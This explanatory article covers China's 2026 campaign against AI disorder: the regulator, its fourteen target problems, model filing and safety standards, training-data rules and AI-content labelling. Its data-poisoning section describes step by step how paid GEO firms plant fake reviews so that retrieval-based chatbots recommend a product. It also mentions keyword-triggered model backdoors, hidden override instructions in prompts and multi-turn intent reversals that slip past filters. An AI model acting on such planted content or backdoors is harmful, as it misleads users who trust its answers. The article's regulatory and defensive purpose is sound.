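# China's 2026 campaign against AI disinformation and "digital swill"

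## The regulator, its clean-up campaigns and the notice of April 30, 2026

On April 30, 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, announced a four-month nationwide campaign against what it calls disorder in AI applications. Its targets range from chatbots that developers never registered with the state to AI videos that give the heroes of classical novels new personalities. *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026), an English report by the state news agency Xinhua, describes the campaign as targeting "disinformation and malicious content generated by AI", which understates its scope. The CAC's announcement ("the notice") lists fourteen problems, seven for each of two phases, and one of them is false information. A CAC official said the campaign's purpose was the orderly development of AI services and the protection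 of users' legitimate rights.

The campaign's Chinese title is 清朗·整治AI应用乱象, roughly "Clear and Bright: Rectifying Disorder in AI Applications". MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026) translates the last word, 乱象, as "disorder", while several other translations use "chaos". The first word, 清朗 (Qinglang), marks the campaign as part of a long series.

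### One office, two names

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is both a state regulator and an office of the Chinese Communist Party. Its state name is 国家互联网信息办公室 (State Internet Information Office), which appears on its *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025). Its Party name is 中央网信办 (Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission). English texts mostly use "Cyberspace Administration of China" for both.

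In Chinese, the regulator seems to choose its name according to the kind of document, using the state office's name for binding rules and the Party office's for campaigns. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), for example, regulates "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for using AI to generate or alter text, sound and images. It is a numbered government order and bears the names of the CAC's director, the industry minister and the minister of public security. The Party office launched a campaign on mobile apps in December 2022, according to a translated notice of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission (2022). Its name also heads the two progress statements on the 2026 AI campaign: Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), of July 6, and Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), of September 2. The same people can therefore set a political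 priority as a Party office and apply the law to a company as a state office.

Provincial and city cyberspace offices do most of the daily work. Each is responsible for the companies based in its area, which the CAC calls territorial responsibility. A few of these offices matter far more than the rest because most large platforms are based in a few places. The CAC reports on Beijing, Shanghai, Zhejiang and Guangdong in both progress statements, and in July it added Jiangsu.

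### What a Qinglang campaign is

A Qinglang campaign is a limited period in which the CAC enforces existing rules more strictly against a named problem. According to the encyclopedia article *Operation Qinglang*, the first took place in 2016 and the series has been annual since 2020, with targets that change from year to year. Each year's programme contains several campaigns, each with its own subject. Language Log's *PRC cyberspace authorities fight against bad memes and distorted pronunciation* describes a 2024 campaign against memes and distorted spellings and pronunciations. Another, in February 2026, was meant to secure a festive and peaceful internet for the Spring Festival.

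The campaigns can target subjects that have little to do with crime. Global Voices' *China's Cyberspace Administration is suppressing 'pessimistic and negative sentiments' online* (2025) covers a two-month campaign that began in September 2025 against content that incites antagonism or violence or amplifies pessimism. The article's examples of flagged material include talk of family trauma and mockery of "bizarre bosses".

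China Daily (2025) reported that in February 2025 the CAC made AI misuse a central focus of its yearly plan for the campaigns. The regulator promised clearer labels on synthetic material and penalties for using AI to spread misinformation or run a "water army", the Chinese term for paid or automated accounts that post in bulk to fake public opinion.

The campaigns make no new law. The CAC publishes a list of problems and passes it down to its local offices, which press the platforms in their territory to search their own services, a step the notice calls "self-inspection and self-correction". The platforms then delete content, close accounts and tighten their filters. The offices check the results and can summon executives, order corrections, issue warnings or fines, or have an app taken down. At the end of a phase, the CAC publishes totals and selected cases. The platforms therefore do most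 of the work. Georgetown University's translators wrote that the 2022 app campaign likewise "puts the onus" on the companies.

The CAC can also enforce the same rules when no campaign is running. Two days before the notice, it announced measures against the video editor Jianying, the Cat Box app and an AI image site for failing to label AI-generated content properly. GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms* (2026) gives the legal basis as the Cybersecurity Law, the rules on generative AI and the rules on labels. A campaign changes how much attention local offices give to such duties, and companies can see from its list where inspectors will look first.

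### The fourteen problems

Phase one of the 2026 campaign covered the companies that build and offer AI, and the CAC described it as governance "at its source". Phase two covered AI-made content that people publish. In that phase, the CAC threatened to penalize individual offenders, website platforms and MCNs (multi-channel networks, the agencies that manage influencers' accounts).

The fullest English version of the notice is GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China deploys the special action*, a machine translation of a post on the CAC's WeChat account. It contains some odd errors, such as "Siasun", the name of a robot manufacturer, where the Chinese evidently has "social robots", meaning automated accounts. But its structure is reliable. In September the CAC sorted its sample cases from phase two under seven headings, which match the translation's seven in substance and order.

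| Phase and number | Problem | What the CAC counts under it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Missing registration | Generative AI services that have to register ("file") their models with the regulator and have not |
| 1.2 | Weak safety and filtering | Models with "deviations in value orientation", few safeguards or poor review; illegal or harmful material in answers or links |
| 1.3 | Training data | Illegal or harmful material, unauthorised use of texts, images, audio or video, thin coverage, too little high-quality text |
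| 1.4 | Data poisoning | Planting false material for models to learn or repeat, including through web pages written to win chatbot recommendations; selling tools for this; chatbot answers without source checks or links |
| 1.5 | Labels | Missing or non-standard marks on AI content, missing metadata, guides and services for removing marks |
| 1.6 | Misuse for illegal activity | Cyberattacks, unauthorised face and voice copying, "digital humans" giving medical or financial advice, AI agents that steal data or account keys |
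| 1.7 | Open-source models | Sharing sites without identity checks, review of uploads or a way to deal with high-risk models and datasets |
| 2.1 | Altered classics and "digital swill" | Distorted literature, films, television series and historical figures; content with muddled logic, empty or wrong values, or distorted cultural understanding |
| 2.2 | False information | Rumours on politics, policy, daily life, foreign relations and emergencies; fake official or media announcements; unscientific claims in medicine, law, finance and education |
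| 2.3 | Impersonation | Face and voice swaps of public figures, synthetic smears, fake intimate pictures, improper "resurrection" of the dead |
| 2.4 | Violent and vulgar content | Abuse, grotesque horror images, sexualised pictures of women, suggestive fiction |
| 2.5 | Harm to minors | Content that hurts or mocks children or shows them pregnant or fighting; violent or disturbing videos with cartoon characters |
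| 2.6 | Water armies | AI-run accounts, bulk registration and posting, trade in accounts, fake traffic and trending topics |
| 2.7 | Rule-breaking products | Counterfeit apps and "shell" apps, adult chat, "one-click undressing", AI fortune-telling, and courses or marketing for such services |

The phases overlap slightly. Face-swapping appears in both, as a service offered without authorisation in 1.6 and as a finished video of a public figure in 2.3. Apps appear again in 2.7, although the rest of the second phase is about content.

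The fourteen points also differ greatly in how much judgment they require of an inspector. An inspector can check whether a model has the registration it needs, and the standard for labels covers measurable things such as size and position. The notice contains no comparable test for "deviations in value orientation" or "empty values". Phase one also includes some entries that would not ordinarily be offences, such as thin coverage in a training set, a quality weakness that every developer has to some degree.

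### What the CAC added to its 2025 list

The CAC had announced a similar campaign a year earlier, on April 30, 2025. It was to last three months, again in two phases, with six problems in the first and seven in the second. Wininger translated the full list in *China Launches Special Campaign to “Clear Up and Rectify the Abuse of AI”*.

The six were:

- unlawful AI products, including unregistered models, "one-click undressing" and the cloning of voices and faces without consent
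- tutorials and sales pitches for such products
- careless management of training data
- weak security measures
- missing labels on AI content
- poor safeguards in sensitive fields, where the CAC complained of "AI prescribing" and of chatbots that nudge people into investments

Phase two covered rumours, other false information, pornographic and vulgar content, impersonation, water armies, rule-breaking apps and harm to minors. Most of the 2026 list is therefore reworked from the older one. It merges rumours and false information into a single point and spreads the point on tutorials across several others.

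MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026) identifies data poisoning, digital humans (AI-animated presenters) and AI agents as the new risks. The CAC's 2026 list also has a point on open-source models and mentions cyberattacks with AI, both absent from its 2025 list. The 2025 point on labels was short because the detailed labelling rules took effect only that September. In 2026 the CAC could address the size, position and transparency of labels and people who sell their removal. The 2025 complaints about training data covered infringing, false or illegally obtained material, and the 2026 notice adds inadequate coverage and quality.

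"Digital swill" is the most conspicuous addition, and the CAC listed it first in phase two. The Chinese term, 数字泔水, refers to the kitchen slops that people feed to pigs, and translators have also used "digital garbage". In 2025 the CAC already covered "low-quality homogeneous writing" under water armies, because it was mass-produced for traffic, and the distortion of historical figures under impersonation. The 2026 campaign made the logic, values and cultural understanding of content grounds for action on their own, even without a fake account or stolen face.

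The 2025 list included fraudsters who use AI to pose as a victim's relatives or friends, and AI apps that get minors addicted. The 2026 notice has no equivalent of either. Its point on minors is about content that depicts or targets children.

These differences matter because some press coverage seems to describe the earlier campaign. The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026) lists AI-enabled fraud first among the targets, but the notice has no heading for fraud. The same article reports that the CAC is coordinating with the Ministry of Public Security and other agencies. The notice, Xinhua's English report and the CAC's statements of July and September mention no partner agency. This is some evidence against a partnership, because the CAC names partners when it has them, as when it issued the 2024 notice on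 online language jointly with the Ministry of Education. The police ministry has a standing role in this field, since the deep synthesis rules give police authorities a share of the supervision, but its part in this campaign is unconfirmed.

### The rules behind the campaign

The oldest AI-specific rules available to the CAC cover recommendation algorithms and took effect in March 2022. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) treats them as the start of Chinese AI regulation. The deep synthesis rules took effect on January 10, 2023, the Interim Measures for generative AI services on August 15, 2023 (Morrison Foerster), and the labelling rules on September 1, 2025. All of these rest on the general laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. The notice cites only the Interim Measures, for registration, and the labelling rules with their mandatory technical standard. It does not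 mention the measures on AI that simulates human personality, which the CAC and four other agencies issued in 2026.

Phase two depends more on older rules on online content in general, the Provisions on the Governance of the Online Information Content Ecosystem, in force since March 2020. The phrase "illegal and harmful information" (违法不良信息), which recurs throughout the campaign, comes from these provisions. It covers two classes of content that carry different duties, which the law firm Zhong Lun (2024) sets out in a guide to the rules for chatbots.

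Illegal information includes content that opposes the basic principles of the constitution or endangers national security. Nobody may produce, copy or publish it. Harmful information includes content that is vulgar or that stirs up discrimination against a group or a region. Material can fall into this class without breaking any law. Content producers must take measures to "prevent and resist" it, a softer duty than the ban on illegal information. The Chinese word for harmful, 不良, literally means "not good", and Wininger translates it as "negative". Platforms must also review posts and comments, patrol in real time and deal with rumours, among other duties. Zhong Lun's lawyers argue that a service like ChatGPT is both a producer and a platform, so its operator has to meet both sets of duties.

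The campaign blurs this distinction. In the notice, the CAC undertakes to "resolutely" clear out both illegal and harmful information, and much of what phase two targets, such as suggestive fiction or grotesque images, looks closer to harmful than illegal. Platforms are expected to delete content that the rules only ask people to resist. In its September statement, the CAC refers to clearing "illegal and harmful" information but gives a single total for "illegal and rule-breaking" information (违法违规信息), a slightly different category, so the results do not show how much of each class was removed.

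### From April to September 2026

During phase one, which ran for a little over two months, the CAC opened a page where the public could complain about AI applications. The Jiangsu office set up its own reporting window for five kinds of violation, including data poisoning and missing labels. On July 6 the CAC published the results of phase one and said phase two would follow. The preview of phase two listed false information, violent and vulgar content, impersonation, harm to minors and water armies. It left out digital swill and altered classics, but both were back at the top of the list by September.

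The CAC issued its September 2 statement just after the four months ended. It gave totals for phase two "to date" and described sample cases under each of the seven headings, with account names partly masked. It did not declare the campaign finished. It said it would review the results, watch for new risks in AI-generated content and act against misuse as it arose.

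## Duties of AI developers and services

Phase one of the campaign made seven demands on the companies that build and run AI systems, and the notice gives only a sentence or two to each. Most of the detail comes from the Interim Measures for generative AI services and from a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on November 1, 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is an English translation of the standard by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The "T" in the standard's number means it is recommended, not mandatory, but its drafters wrote it to support filing and testing, so a company that ignores it will probably have trouble when it files. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, MiniMax and a research institute of the police ministry helped draft it.

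### Filing

A company must file a generative AI service if it offers the service to the public in mainland China and the service can shape public opinion or mobilise people. This test is broad enough that a chatbot that answers anyone's questions easily meets it, though a tool that removes background noise from recordings probably does not. The Interim Measures set no minimum number of users. Under the newer rules on AI that simulates human personality, 解 and colleagues explain, a provider must carry out a safety assessment once it has a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, among other triggers.

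The national Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) handles filings from services with their own models, while local cyberspace offices register apps that only call a filed model. These apps usually use an API, a programming interface that sends the user's text to another company's model and returns the answer. By October 31, 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 apps or functions had registered, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The 133 services filed in September and October include three that run on mobile phones and one that offers humanlike interaction.

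Both lists are growing faster than they did in 2025. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives totals of 748 filings and 435 registrations at the end of 2025. The lists therefore gained 497 filings and 520 registrations in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 and 330 in all of 2025. The campaign may have pushed some latecomers to file, but the number of AI products was rising anyway, and the totals don't show how much each factor contributed.

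The totals also don't show how many services are missing. People's Daily Online's *AI applications gain momentum as China advances intelligent internet development* (2026) reports that China had released more than 1,500 large models by the end of 2025, about twice the number of filed services. Many of the unfiled models may not have required filing. A model that a company uses only in its own factory, for example, is exempt. The CAC's list also counts services, not models, so several entries can use the same model.

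An app that calls a filed model must still show the model's name and filing or launch number in a prominent place or on the product page, which lets users and inspectors look it up. The standard treats both the company that sells API access and the company that runs the app as service providers. The simpler registration route is open only to apps that call filed models, so an app built on an unfiled model, including a foreign one, cannot use it.

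Under the deep synthesis rules, companies that provide or technically support influential services for generating or altering media must also file their algorithms with the regulator. The company behind a popular face-swapping app may therefore have to file both its algorithm and its generative AI service.

To file, a company first has to carry out a safety assessment, and it applies through its local cyberspace office. The standard describes what an assessor should look at, from contracts with data suppliers to the model's answers. Its main numerical tests are these:

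| Item | Requirement in the standard |
|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Excluded if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or harmful |
| Training data, checked by hand | At least 4,000 items for each medium, such as text or images; at least 96% clean |
| Training data, checked by software | At least 10% of the data for each medium; at least 98% clean |
| The model's answers | At least 90% of a sample free of all 31 listed risks |
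| Keyword library for filtering | At least 10,000 keywords, with weekly updates |
| Questions for testing answers | At least 2,000, with monthly updates |
| Questions for testing refusals | At least 500 that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, with monthly updates |

The standard also sets a minimum number of keywords and questions for each risk. These minimums total 2,500 keywords and 1,130 questions, so developers have to choose most of the keywords and over two fifths of the questions themselves. This gives them some room to write an easier test, although the assessor can also look at the question bank.

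CSET's editors doubt that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, given that Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. A filing test examines a model at one point in time. The standard calls for a new safety assessment after an important update, but the company may do it in-house.

### Filtering and "value orientation"

The standard expects a provider to check both what users type and what the model returns.

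The provider screens prompts with keywords and classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories. If a user keeps entering illegal or harmful material, or does so too often in one day, the provider must suspend that user's service, and it must announce this rule in advance. It must also watch for inputs that attack the model, such as hidden instructions meant to override the model's own. It needs enough monitoring staff for the size of the service.

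The standard lists 31 risks for answers, in five groups. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as subversion, pornography and false information. Nine are forms of discrimination, such as by region, age or occupation. Five are commercial violations, including copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation or the use of someone's likeness without permission. The last two, which apply to sensitive services such as medical or financial information, are answers that are grossly wrong and answers that contain no gross error but don't help the user.

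The notice extends the duty to links. A chatbot can write a harmless paragraph and still breach the rules if the paragraph links to a website or a cloud folder with banned material. Links are harder to police than text because the owner of a page can change it after the chatbot has cited it.

The standard requires a model to refuse only questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously try to draw out illegal or harmful content. The model has to answer all others, so a provider cannot have it refuse every sensitive question. The 500 questions that the model should answer must include at least 20 each on China's political system, its history, its ethnic groups, gender, and health.

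In GMT8 Press's translation, the CAC describes "deviations in value orientation" as arising while a company designs, trains and deploys a model, and treats poor filtering as a separate complaint. The phrase therefore seems to refer to the output a model tends to produce before filtering. The closest match in the standard is the group of risks under "socialist core values".

The standard similarly defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any other processing, and applies the 90% requirement to that output. If a model praises a terrorist attack and a keyword filter blocks the answer, the answer still counts against the model even though the user never sees it. A developer therefore has to train the model itself to give safe answers, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further) on examples that human annotators have marked as safe or unsafe.

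The requirement also allows up to one answer in ten to fail. The test questions deliberately cover the 31 risks, and ordinary users ask such questions far less often, so this limit is less lax than it sounds. But a pass rate only counts bad answers. Neither the notice nor the standard specifies how an inspector should recognise a deviation in a model that scores, say, 93%, though the CAC can presumably still find one in such a model.

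Filters also have trouble with meaning that builds up over a conversation. Xinhua reported that Zhipu, a Beijing model developer, told the authorities it now cross-checks exchanges in which the user's intent reverses after several turns. A filter that reads one message at a time would miss these reversals.

### Training data

The Interim Measures require a provider to keep a ledger of its data sources, recording whether each is lawful and who owns the intellectual property. The standard then sets different conditions for different sources:

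- For open-source datasets, the developer must follow the licence or obtain authorisation.
- For data that it collects itself, it needs records of the collection and must respect a website's instructions to web crawlers, the programs that copy pages automatically.
- For purchased data, it needs a valid contract and the seller's commitments on source, quality and safety, with supporting documents.
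- For users' own inputs, it needs a record of their authorisation and must offer an easy way to opt out, for example within four clicks of the main screen.

Using personal information requires the person's consent, and using sensitive personal information requires separate consent. An assessor tests part of this by sampling at least 1,000 items from the self-collected data and looking for collection records, then checks 100 of those items for material whose owners had prohibited its collection.

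Before collecting data from a website, supplier or open dataset, the developer samples it and does not use it if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful. After collection, the developer samples the data again with the same limit, then filters everything it has kept. A website with 4% illegal or harmful material would pass the source test, but a training set made only of its unfiltered pages would be 96% clean, which would just pass the manual check and fail the automated one.

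The standard uses "illegal and harmful information" more broadly than the general rules on online content do. The term mainly covers 29 of the standard's 31 risks, including copyright infringement and the disclosure of trade secrets, so a pirated novel can count even if nothing in it is offensive.

The gap between rules and practice is probably widest in copyright. The lawyer Chen Chengzheng, in slides that Fujian province's industry department put online, argues that copying works for training is reproduction under Chinese copyright law. Companies mostly do it for commercial purposes, so in his view the law's fair use exceptions do not cover it and they need the owner's explicit permission. He concedes that developers generally cannot get permission from every owner because training takes so much data. He advises them to buy data from suppliers who guarantee their rights to it, spot-check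 the suppliers' documents, and use material that needs no permission, such as laws and works whose copyright has expired.

Chen's slides also include a criminal case in which a Shanghai company and its staff bypassed another firm's anti-scraping protections and took video data from its servers. This counted as the crime of illegally obtaining data from a computer system. An AI developer that scrapes a protected site thus risks prosecution as well as an order to correct its training set.

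The standard gives weaker support to the notice's complaints about thin coverage and too little high-quality text. Under the standard, developers should use several sources for each language and medium and combine Chinese and foreign data "reasonably", but it gives no ratio. An inspector can easily find a developer that used a single source of English text, but it is hard to see what else would count as a breach.

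### Data poisoning and GEO

Data poisoning means planting false or manipulated material so that AI models learn it or repeat it in their answers. The notice mentions tampering with training data, forging authoritative data and "malicious marketing" through generative engine optimization (GEO). GEO is the practice of writing and placing web content so that chatbots will cite or recommend it. The notice also covers people who teach these methods or sell tools for them on shopping platforms.

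When someone slips false examples into a training set, they affect the model's answers until the developer retrains or corrects it. Generative engine optimization (GEO) usually targets the web pages a chatbot retrieves, not the model itself. Many chatbots search the web when a user asks a question and give the model the pages they find, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Whoever controls those pages can influence the answer, but the influence fades once the pages disappear from the search results.

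The Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, warns in *污染数据、操控榜单 你信任的AI可能已被“投毒”!* that AI systems take in web content during both training and retrieval, so a small amount of false material can become a "standard answer". A fake review that a chatbot retrieves today may also end up in the next model's training data.

The ministry separately describes "model poisoning", in which an attacker alters the model itself through fine-tuning, a plug-in or a tampered interface. The model works normally until a certain keyword or type of product comes up, then gives the answer the attacker wanted. This is hard to detect through ordinary review because most answers are fine. The standard requires developers to inspect their models regularly for such backdoors and repair any they find.

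GEO became a public issue in China through the March 15 consumer rights show on the state broadcaster CCTV. As Datayuan, a Chinese publication on the data industry, recounts in *解决AI数据“投毒”问题,刻不容缓*, an undercover reporter followed the process from start to finish. Merchants paid GEO firms, which spread promotional articles full of keywords across the web so that chatbots would recommend those merchants. In general terms, a case might go like this:

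1. A maker of air purifiers pays a GEO firm to improve its standing with chatbots.
2. The firm writes dozens of invented reviews and comparisons and posts them on different sites under different names. The texts repeat the words that buyers use in their questions.
3. A user asks a chatbot which purifier suits a small flat.
4. The chatbot searches the web and retrieves ten pages, six of which are planted.
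5. The model sees six apparently separate reviewers who agree, and it recommends the purifier.

The chatbot has summarised its sources correctly, and the answer is still false.

The notice partly blames chatbot services for this. It criticises them for failing to cross-check the sources they cite, warn users of risks and mark their reference links. In the example, links would let the user see that most of the praise comes from unknown accounts, and a warning might say that the answer rests on unverified reviews. Cross-checking would help only if the chatbot compared the reviews with something independent, such as laboratory tests, because the planted pages all support each other. The CAC does not say how many sources a chatbot must compare or which ones it should trust. Until it does, a service with visible links and a standard warning could probably argue that it has complied, even if its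 recommendations are easy to manipulate.

The people who plant the material may also break consumer law. Li Fumin, an academic at Shandong University of Finance and Economics quoted by Coinlive, calls the practice a new type of unfair competition. In his view, it violates consumers' rights to know and to fair trade because they receive marketing without realising it. The industry has also started to respond. OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation and Content Manipulation Spark Regulatory Crackdown in China*, an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, mentions standardisation and enforcement work by the China Advertising Association and the social platform Xiaohongshu.

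A firm that improves its own honest web pages so that chatbots can find them probably does not violate the notice. Suppose the purifier maker publishes accurate specifications and prices under its own name, answers common questions clearly and arranges the page so that software can read it. This is literally GEO, since the firm wants chatbots to cite it. But the notice's complaint is about malicious marketing and forged data, and this firm has neither forged anything nor hidden its identity.

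A firm's position would be less clear if it paid bloggers to publish accurate reviews without disclosing the payment. Readers and chatbots would treat the reviews as independent opinions, so Li's objection to hidden marketing would still apply. The notice does not make clear whether accurate but undisclosed promotion counts as poisoning. If the firm posted the same accurate text from hundreds of accounts, it would come under the campaign's separate point on water armies.

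### Open-source models

The notice also applies to "open-source communities", sites where developers share models and datasets, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, a large Chinese platform. The CAC expects these sites to verify users' identities, review uploaded datasets and model code, have an emergency procedure and deal promptly with high-risk material.

The notice cites no specific rule for these duties. The Interim Measures fit hosting sites poorly, because they govern services that generate content for the public, while a hosting site mainly distributes files. The notice also doesn't define "high-risk". A dataset of stolen medical records would presumably qualify, as would a model tuned to produce fake nudes. A capable general model is harder to classify, because nearly any such model can do harm if a user removes its safeguards.

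Removal also has limited effect, because deleting a file from the site does not delete the copies people have already downloaded. The authorities removed nine datasets in phase one and did not report removing any open models. But the standard adds a second check, since a developer that trains on an open dataset must sample it like any other source and reject it if it exceeds the 5% limit, even if the hosting site allowed it.

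The Interim Measures do not apply to people who only do research or use a model internally and offer no service to the public in mainland China. A developer who downloads an open model and runs it on her own computer for private use therefore does not have to file, build a library of 10,000 keywords or test the model's refusals. The hosting site may have to check her identity, but she does not have to report what she does with the model. A company that gives the same model only to its own employees is in the same position.

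Other laws still apply to her. If she generates a fake nude of a colleague and posts it, she can be held liable even though she ran the model privately. If she puts the model on a public website, even for free, she becomes a provider, and she must file or register if the service can influence public opinion.

If the model's maker has filed it and she uses it unchanged, she could argue that her site directly calls a filed model and needs only local registration. That argument is weaker if she has fine-tuned the model, because the version that was tested may behave differently from hers. The CAC's announcement does not address this case.

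### Illegal services

Both phases of the campaign cover AI services that the CAC considers illegal in themselves. The penalties depend partly on how the operator responds. In its September statement, the CAC threatened to penalize operators who refuse to correct violations.

**Cloned and shell apps.** A counterfeit app imitates a well-known product. A shell app puts a new interface on someone else's model, often presenting the model as its own. Not every such wrapper can be illegal, since the CAC has overseen the registration of 955 apps and functions that call other companies' models. The difference must lie in registration and honesty. An app that names its underlying model and shows its registration number is legitimate, but the same app could count as a shell if it does neither. App stores are well placed to check this, and Huawei's now reviews the filing of generative AI apps.

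**Sexual and other banned functions.** The notice's point on adult chat, "one-click undressing" (turning a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude) and AI fortune-telling also covers marketing and courses, so a seller can breach it without running a model. In September the CAC reported cases from several platforms that host AI agents (here, chatbot characters). Some characters had pornographic material in their cover pictures, descriptions and conversations, so an operator that screens only conversations would miss the material in the pictures and descriptions.

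**Face and voice copying.** The deep synthesis rules let companies offer tools that edit faces and voices, but the person whose face or voice is edited must consent separately, for instance through a pop-up window in the tool. The notice targets services that skip this step and people who use stolen images in live broadcasts. A customer may clone his own voice for an audiobook if the service has asked for his consent. If he uploads a recording of an actor, the actor must consent, and the customer cannot do so for him by clicking on the pop-up.

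**Digital humans.** The notice objects to animated presenters that give financial advice, medical consultations or other professional services. Separate draft rules, which the CAC published for comment in April 2026, would require the words "digital human" to stay on screen throughout. They would also require providers to delete a person's digital copy if that person withdraws consent.

It is less clear whether the objection extends to AI advice in general. Under the standard, companies that offer medical, psychological or financial information through AI should provide protection that matches the risk. A text chatbot that explains a blood test therefore looks permissible if it has that protection. An animated doctor in a white coat who gives a diagnosis is close to what the CAC mainly objects to, probably because viewers may mistake the figure for a qualified person. A labelled digital presenter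 who reads out a hospital's own leaflet falls between these cases, and the notice does not specify whether the hospital's approval would be enough.

**Cyberattacks and AI agents.** The notice covers break-ins and sabotage carried out with AI, as well as agents that steal user data or account keys. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, such as booking a ticket or sorting a mailbox, and it often needs the user's passwords to do so. Holding passwords therefore cannot be the offence, but an agent that copies them to its developer's server for another purpose clearly breaches the rule.

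The notice is hard to apply when a user has given an agent broad permission. Suppose a user lets an agent read her mailbox to find an invoice, and it also stores her contacts to improve its later work. Her permission to read the mailbox perhaps did not cover storing the contacts. The notice refers to theft and privacy infringement but sets no test for how specific a user's permission must be, so an inspector would have to turn to the general law on personal information.

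## Labels on AI-generated content

Of everything in phase one, the labeling requirements reach furthest beyond AI developers. They create duties for the company whose tool makes a picture, the user who posts it, the platform that shows it and the app store that distributes the tool. The basic duty dates from the deep synthesis rules of 2022, which required a conspicuous mark in a reasonable place but left the details open. The Cyberspace Administration of China supplied those details in its *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), issued with the industry ministry, the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator. The measures and the accompanying mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, took effect on September 1, 2025.

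### Explicit and implicit labels

An explicit label is a mark that people can see or hear. An implicit label is information that software can read in a file's metadata (the descriptive data stored with the file).

Explicit labels are compulsory only in some cases. Under the deep synthesis rules, a tool must add one if its output could confuse or mislead the public and the tool has a listed function, such as imitating human writing, cloning voices or swapping faces. The list ends with a broad entry for any service that generates content or significantly changes it. Other tools must offer an explicit label as an option. Implicit labels are required regardless of these conditions, so a generated company logo needs one even if it would mislead nobody.

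The standard sets out the form of explicit labels:

| Content | Form | Position | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Words, or a small "AI" mark like the "TM" on a trademark | Start, end or a suitable place in the middle | Legible type and colour |
| Image | Words | Edge or corner | Characters at least 5% as high as the picture's shortest side |
| Audio | Spoken words, or a rhythm of short-long, short-short | Start, end or a suitable place in the middle | Normal speaking speed, or a clear rhythm |
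| Video | Words | Edge or corner of the opening frames; may appear again later | The same 5%, for at least two seconds |

Labels that use words must include "AI" or its Chinese equivalent, and either "generated" or "synthesised". The rhythm used to label audio is Morse code for "AI".

In a high-definition video whose shorter side is 1,080 pixels, the label's characters must be at least 54 pixels high, which is easy to read. But the label needs to appear for only two seconds at the start, so viewers who skip the opening or see only a later clip will miss it. Chatbots can meet the standard with a permanent notice at the top or bottom of the window. Exported answers don't include that notice, so the measures require exported files to carry their own explicit label.

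The implicit label has five parts: whether AI made the content, the name or code of the tool's provider, the provider's number for the item, the name or code of the platform that spreads it, and the platform's number for it. Two optional fields can hold security data, such as a digital signature that reveals later changes to the metadata. The standard also lets providers choose whether to add digital watermarks, which are hidden in the sound or picture itself.

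Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC's network technology bureau, explained this choice in a February 2026 article, translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*. Watermarks are more robust, he wrote, but many small and medium-sized platforms lack the skills to handle them. The CAC therefore chose metadata, which is easy to write and read but easier to lose than a watermark.

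Users can ask for a copy without an explicit label. A film studio, for example, may not want "AI-generated" across a shot it still has to edit. The provider may supply the unlabelled copy if its user agreement makes the studio responsible for labelling, and it must keep a record of the recipient for at least six months. The label in the metadata is still required. But if the provider deletes its records after six months, an investigator may be able to use the number in the metadata to identify the tool but not the recipient.

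### One video on two platforms

Suppose a woman asks a video tool for a ten-second clip of a flooded street.

1. The tool puts "AI-generated" in a corner of the opening frames. In the metadata it writes the value 1, meaning that the content is AI-made, with its provider's name and a unique number. No platform has handled the file yet, so the tool repeats its own details in the platform's fields.
2. The woman uploads the clip to a platform. The measures oblige her to declare that it is AI-generated.
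3. The platform checks the metadata, finds the value 1 and shows a notice beside the clip. It writes its own name and number into the platform's fields.
4. Another user saves the clip, with its metadata intact, and uploads it to a second platform. This platform also finds the value 1, shows a notice and overwrites the first platform's details.

The file now identifies the tool and the second platform. It no longer identifies the first, because the CAC decided to keep only the latest platform to save storage and processing costs. An investigator who finds the clip on the second platform can trace it to the tool but can't tell from the file where it first spread.

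If the second user had uploaded a screen recording instead, the new file would probably have no implicit label. The measures provide for this with three possible results:

| What the platform finds | Result | Value in the metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata that clearly identifies the content as AI-generated | Confirmed | 1 |
| No implicit label, but the user declares AI content | Possible | 2 |
| No implicit label and no declaration, but the platform detects an explicit label or other traces of AI | Suspected | 3 |

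Platforms label content as only "possible" AI content when the user who uploads it declares it AI-generated. They usually can't check the declaration, and a stronger notice would let people discredit real footage by uploading it with a false declaration.

In a fourth outcome, the platform finds no metadata, receives no declaration and detects nothing, so viewers see no notice. The measures specify what a platform must do once it has detected traces of AI, but Yu confirms that they do not require it to run detection. In the example, the recording still shows the tool's label in its opening frames. If the user cuts those two seconds, whether viewers are told that the recording is AI-generated depends on the user's honesty and on any detection the platform chooses to run.

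In May 2026, the CAC tried to make labelling less dependent on uploaders' honesty. According to Xinhua's *China mandates content labeling for short videos* (2026), platforms must now make uploaders of short videos choose a label before they can publish. The choices are fictional or dramatised content, AI-generated content, marketing, reposted content and personal opinion. People who have filmed real events can select "no label required", which viewers do not see. Uploaders who want to hide their use of AI must therefore select a false option, and can no longer claim to have overlooked an optional box. However, they apparently pick only one label even when several apply, as with an AI-generated comic sketch that advertises a product.

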